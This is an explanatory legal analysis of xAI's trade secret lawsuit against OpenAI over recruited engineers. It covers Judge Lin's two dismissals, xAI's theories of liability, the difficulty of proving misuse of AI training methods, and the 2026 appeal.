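On 24 September 2025, less than four weeks after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI in the same federal court (case 3:25-cv-08133). Bloomberg Law reported that xAI accused OpenAI of recruiting at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" to get at its secrets, and of directing or encouraging them to steal confidential information. This case was harder to make than the one against Li because xAI had to connect OpenAI itself to the alleged theft, and Judge Lin ruled twice that it had not done so.

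xAI originally brought three claims: misappropriation under the DTSA, interference with its business prospects, and a violation of California's unfair competition law. The trade secret claim was always the main one, and xAI left the unfair competition claim out of its last complaint.

### A recruiter's messages and a disputed presentation

In its first complaint, xAI alleged that on 13 July 2025 Li gave OpenAI an interview presentation containing confidential information. According to the summary in OpenAI's motion to dismiss, xAI said OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with the presentation and "strung Li along" for more than a week. On 24 July an OpenAI recruiter told him over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she was sending him a link, which xAI believed led to cloud storage. The alleged copying took place the next day, and OpenAI sent Li a job offer on 28 July.

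xAI alleged that Li uploaded the source code to a personal cloud account, not to the recruiter's link. This leaves a gap in the story that the sequence of events suggests, in which OpenAI held out for something better than the presentation, gave Li a place to upload it, and then rewarded him.

xAI also pointed to a message in which the recruiter replied "nw!" to Li around the time of one of his downloads. Judge Lin read this as a positive reaction, but xAI did not know what Li had written. OpenAI says the recruiter knew nothing about any download.

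In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI said the link opened a recruiting folder with documents about benefits and pay, and that the recruiter sent an updated link with the offer a few days later. Li could not upload to the folder or download from it. OpenAI reproduced the recruiter's emails and accused xAI of leaving them out on purpose, since xAI had access to Li's email account. The emails are better evidence than either side's description of them, but they do not show everything the recruiter and Li wrote to each other on Signal.

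OpenAI denied that Li gave a presentation on 13 July and said discovery would prove he had not. No court has tested that denial. xAI kept relying on an interview presentation in its later complaints, and Judge Lin had to assume that it took place when she ruled on OpenAI's motions to dismiss.

### Fraiture and the other six

Jimmy Fraiture, another xAI engineer, dealt with the same recruiter and did join OpenAI, accepting its offer by 30 July and starting on 2 September. xAI alleges that on 31 July he used Apple's AirDrop to copy source code to a personal device, and that he took a video of Musk discussing non-public information about the company.

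xAI's first complaint undercut its own case about him. It alleged that Fraiture deleted the code while he was still on garden leave, the period when a departing employee stays on the payroll but no longer works. If so, he did not have the code when he started his new job.

The allegations about the other six were weaker. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California went through them in *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), a tentative ruling she issued on 30 January, four days before the hearing on OpenAI's motion.

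| Former employees | What xAI alleged | Judge Lin's tentative view |
|---|---|---|
| A senior finance executive | He was hostile when xAI asked him to certify that he had kept nothing | Departing employees can be hostile for many reasons |
| Two employees | They shared xAI information with an unnamed third party | xAI did not show that it was a trade secret, or that they shared it for OpenAI's benefit |
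| One employee | He tried to access xAI information | He did not succeed |
| Two employees | They moved to OpenAI | xAI alleged no specific actions by either |

xAI accused the finance executive of a "corrupt bargain" with OpenAI. OpenAI replied that he had no contact with it until several weeks after he left xAI, and that he quit because he would not tolerate unlawful activity he had seen there. He has made that accusation in an arbitration claim against xAI.

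### Testing each theory on Li

xAI had four possible routes to holding OpenAI liable for what Li did. OpenAI might have acquired the secrets itself, used them, induced Li to take them, or been responsible for him as his employer.

The claim that OpenAI acquired the source code failed because xAI did not allege that the code ever moved from Li's own accounts and devices to OpenAI's. The presentation was a stronger basis for an acquisition claim, since it would have shown information directly to OpenAI's staff. But xAI also had to allege facts that met the DTSA's knowledge requirement, and in January Judge Lin found that it had not.

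xAI had even less support for its theory that OpenAI used the trade secrets. Li never worked at OpenAI, so he could not have applied xAI's methods there, and xAI had no facts suggesting that anyone at OpenAI had done so.

Inducement fitted xAI's allegations best, because an employer can encourage a theft without handling the files. Judge Lin accepted for the purposes of the motion that Li downloaded the code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and that the recruiter used Signal and cloud storage and replied "nw!" to something. The judge did not think those facts made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged him to steal. A recruiter who knew nothing about the copying could have done the same things.

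xAI also relied on the substantial pay that OpenAI offered. OpenAI answered that xAI itself had given Li millions of dollars in cash and shares, so a large offer proved nothing. It argued that xAI would have to allege that OpenAI paid more than Li was worth without the stolen files. That would be very hard to show for a senior AI engineer in 2025, when there was no settled market price for one.

An employer can also be liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the employer's benefit. This rule could not apply to Li, who never worked for OpenAI. It could apply to Fraiture, but only if he used the secrets after he joined OpenAI. Judge Lin reasoned that otherwise a company would face liability whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from their last employer, which she called "a hair's breadth away" from punishing mere possession.

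A plaintiff can meet this standard. In *Flexport v. Freightmate AI* (2025), Judge Lin let a similar claim against a new employer go ahead. According to OpenAI's motion, Flexport alleged that its former employee still had the secrets, that the new company was using them to launch products at "incredible" speed, and that one product had functions similar to the stolen source code. xAI alleged nothing comparable about any OpenAI product.

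### The dismissal of February 2026

At the hearing on 3 February, xAI asked Judge Lin to consider the whole pattern instead of one employee at a time, arguing that the "whole gestalt" of its allegations was enough (Atkins, 2026, *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*). This argument has some merit, because two engineers who were talking to the same recruiter allegedly copied source code within six days of each other, which looks more suspicious than either incident alone. But one recruiter may well handle several candidates from the same company, and people about to change jobs sometimes take files without any prompting.

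Judge Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". She acknowledged that several employees had taken information at around the same time and that two had exchanged encrypted messages with one recruiter. But she held that this, "without more", did not make it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged them, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint.

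Tishler gave conflicting accounts of the complaint that Judge Lin dismissed. In an October 2025 post for Beck Reed Riden, she wrote that xAI now accused OpenAI of building xAI's methods into its own training systems, and that Li had opened his accounts from OpenAI's network. In February, she wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets or built them into its systems. The later account matches Judge Lin's reading, and the claim about OpenAI's network is hard to reconcile with the fact that Li never started work there.

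### How the restraining order weakened this suit

In September 2025, xAI won a restraining order that barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files were gone, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Tishler argues that the order protected xAI's secrets but also meant that xAI could never allege that Li had used them in a job at OpenAI.

xAI had little choice. It could hardly let an engineer who had allegedly taken its code start work at a competitor in order to build a better lawsuit. The order was also not the only obstacle. OpenAI has not said why it withdrew the offer, and it might have done so anyway once xAI accused Li of theft. Fraiture did start work at OpenAI, and xAI's claim about him failed too, because it had no facts showing that he used anything there.

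### A complaint built around the slides

xAI did not want to file its new complaint by the March deadline. It asked for a six-month pause so that it could gather evidence through other litigation and use that evidence against OpenAI. Judge Lin refused on 9 March, on the ground that a plaintiff must investigate its claims before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

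In its second amended complaint, xAI narrowed the case to Li and the presentation, and added a motive. According to The Jakarta Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI said OpenAI knew that its forthcoming ChatGPT update "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning. xAI also said that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, and that Li was an expert in both. xAI alleged that OpenAI usually asks candidates to present a past project, had Li meet leaders of its teams in those fields, and must have known what he would talk about.

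xAI also had a slide deck. It said the slides covered Grok's training recipes and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training), the problems xAI had run into, and which methods had worked best. The first page bore the words "confidential material". An xAI engineer had reviewed the deck and confirmed that it disclosed several trade secrets.

xAI did not allege that Li displayed those slides, and it did not file a copy with the court, though it could have asked to do so under seal. Judge Lin therefore could not tell how much detail the slides contained. If OpenAI's engineers did see them, they may have learned something valuable, because a list of what a competitor tried and what failed can save months of experiments, even without any code.

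Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit again on 15 June 2026, this time for good. She treated asking candidates about their past work as a routine part of hiring. xAI had argued that requesting a technical talk on a competitor's proprietary methods is different from asking an ordinary question about experience. Lin replied that xAI had alleged only the ordinary kind of request, and had no facts showing that OpenAI asked for anything proprietary or that Li could not discuss his field without giving away secrets.

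xAI argued that OpenAI's continued interest in Li after the talk was itself encouragement to steal. Judge Lin accepted that this might count, but only if the interviewers knew or should have known that they had heard trade secrets. xAI's best evidence for that was the label on the first page. To rely on it, she reasoned, xAI needed three assumptions, and each had an innocent alternative:

- Li showed the first page or read out the label. He might instead have used the slides as private notes.
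- The interviewers took "confidential" to refer to xAI's information. They might have thought it referred to his nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI, which covered the recruitment process.
- They realized that the information was a trade secret. They might have thought it was merely sensitive.

Her alternative on the second point is the least convincing, because most readers would assume that a confidentiality label on a deck about Grok's training protects xAI. The third point is harder for xAI to answer, since companies keep many things confidential that are not trade secrets.

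Judge Lin contrasted Li's slides with a report in *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019). The defendant in that case allegedly received the report, marked with Genentech's name and "Internal Only", along with an instruction not to show it to others. xAI did not allege that the label on Li's slides named xAI or that he asked his interviewers to keep the talk to themselves.

xAI made one more argument, based on Li's silence. In separate litigation, Li had invoked his Fifth Amendment privilege when asked whether he shared any xAI trade secrets with OpenAI, and xAI wanted the judge to infer that he had. She answered that this would still not show what OpenAI knew.

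Lack of knowledge was enough to defeat the claim that Li disclosed secrets to OpenAI, but Judge Lin also reasoned that OpenAI had, at most, passively received them. She refused to let xAI amend its complaint again because it had already had several chances to state a valid claim.

### Why use is hard to prove from outside

Neither dismissal addressed how xAI could prove that its code or methods had shaped an OpenAI model. Plaintiffs in older technology cases could often point to something visible in the product. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the defendant's software had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's, which suggested someone had copied the code.

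*WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), the self-driving car case, depended on the start-up's implausibly quick progress, but Tishler also describes physical evidence. The start-up had mounted its radar at the front center of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. WeRide's expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position.

A chatbot offers few clues of this kind because customers use only the finished model, while the software that trained it stays on the company's own computers. If OpenAI had copied a bug from xAI's training code, the bug might have slowed a training run without any detectable effect on ChatGPT's answers.

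Tishler calls this a "black box" problem and quotes Sam Altman's 2024 admission that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. That probably overstates one part of the difficulty. A court can find out whether engineers copied a file by comparing the two companies' code and reading the engineers' messages, without understanding a model's reasoning. xAI's obstacle was getting that evidence, because it could not demand OpenAI's records until its suit survived a motion to dismiss. Even with those records, it would be harder to prove that someone reused a training method learned from a slide, since an engineer can implement the same method in new code.

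Tishler suggests that plaintiffs check a competitor's papers and patent filings for signs of the stolen work before they sue. This might help if a company publishes its methods, but leading AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, for the same reason xAI does.

### The appeal

xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July 2026 and filed its opening brief in August. In the brief it argues that Judge Lin misapplied the DTSA and wrongly discounted supporting allegations from former xAI employees. Her decision "sets an impossibly high bar" and gives bad actors a "roadmap" for avoiding liability, xAI wrote, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

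The argument has some force, because a company that wanted a recruit to bring secrets would be unlikely to put the request in an email, and the evidence would be in its own files or in encrypted messages. A plaintiff who must describe the request before seeing that evidence may lose a good case. xAI can also argue that Judge Lin chose OpenAI's explanation of the confidentiality label over xAI's, when a court at this stage should draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor.

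But *Flexport* shows that the bar can be met, and a newer case may too. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district over hardware secrets. According to The Next Web, Apple alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions during their interviews. If true, Apple's account describes the kind of direct request that xAI could not. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets, and no court has ruled on whether the account is true.

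The Ninth Circuit will decide the legal questions without deferring to Judge Lin. To revive the claim that Li disclosed secrets in his presentation, xAI must overturn her finding on OpenAI's knowledge. It must also either overturn her rule on passive receipt or persuade the court that OpenAI induced Li, since inducement is active conduct. As of early December 2026, neither an answering brief from OpenAI nor a decision has been reported.

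### The wider conflict

From the start, OpenAI has treated the suit as part of a personal feud. After each dismissal, it issued the same statement, calling the case "yet another front in Mr. Musk's ongoing campaign of harassment", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

On the day xAI gave notice of its appeal, OpenAI asked Judge Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith (Daily Journal, *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit*, 2026). xAI's admission that it needed more evidence may help OpenAI, but the judge's remark that xAI may have valid claims against some former employees counts against the request. No ruling has been reported.

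Musk's side has had one success against OpenAI. In November 2025 a Texas judge refused, without giving reasons, to dismiss the antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). On 18 May 2026, four weeks before the final dismissal of the trade secret suit, a federal jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim against OpenAI and Altman in the larger case over OpenAI's nonprofit mission.
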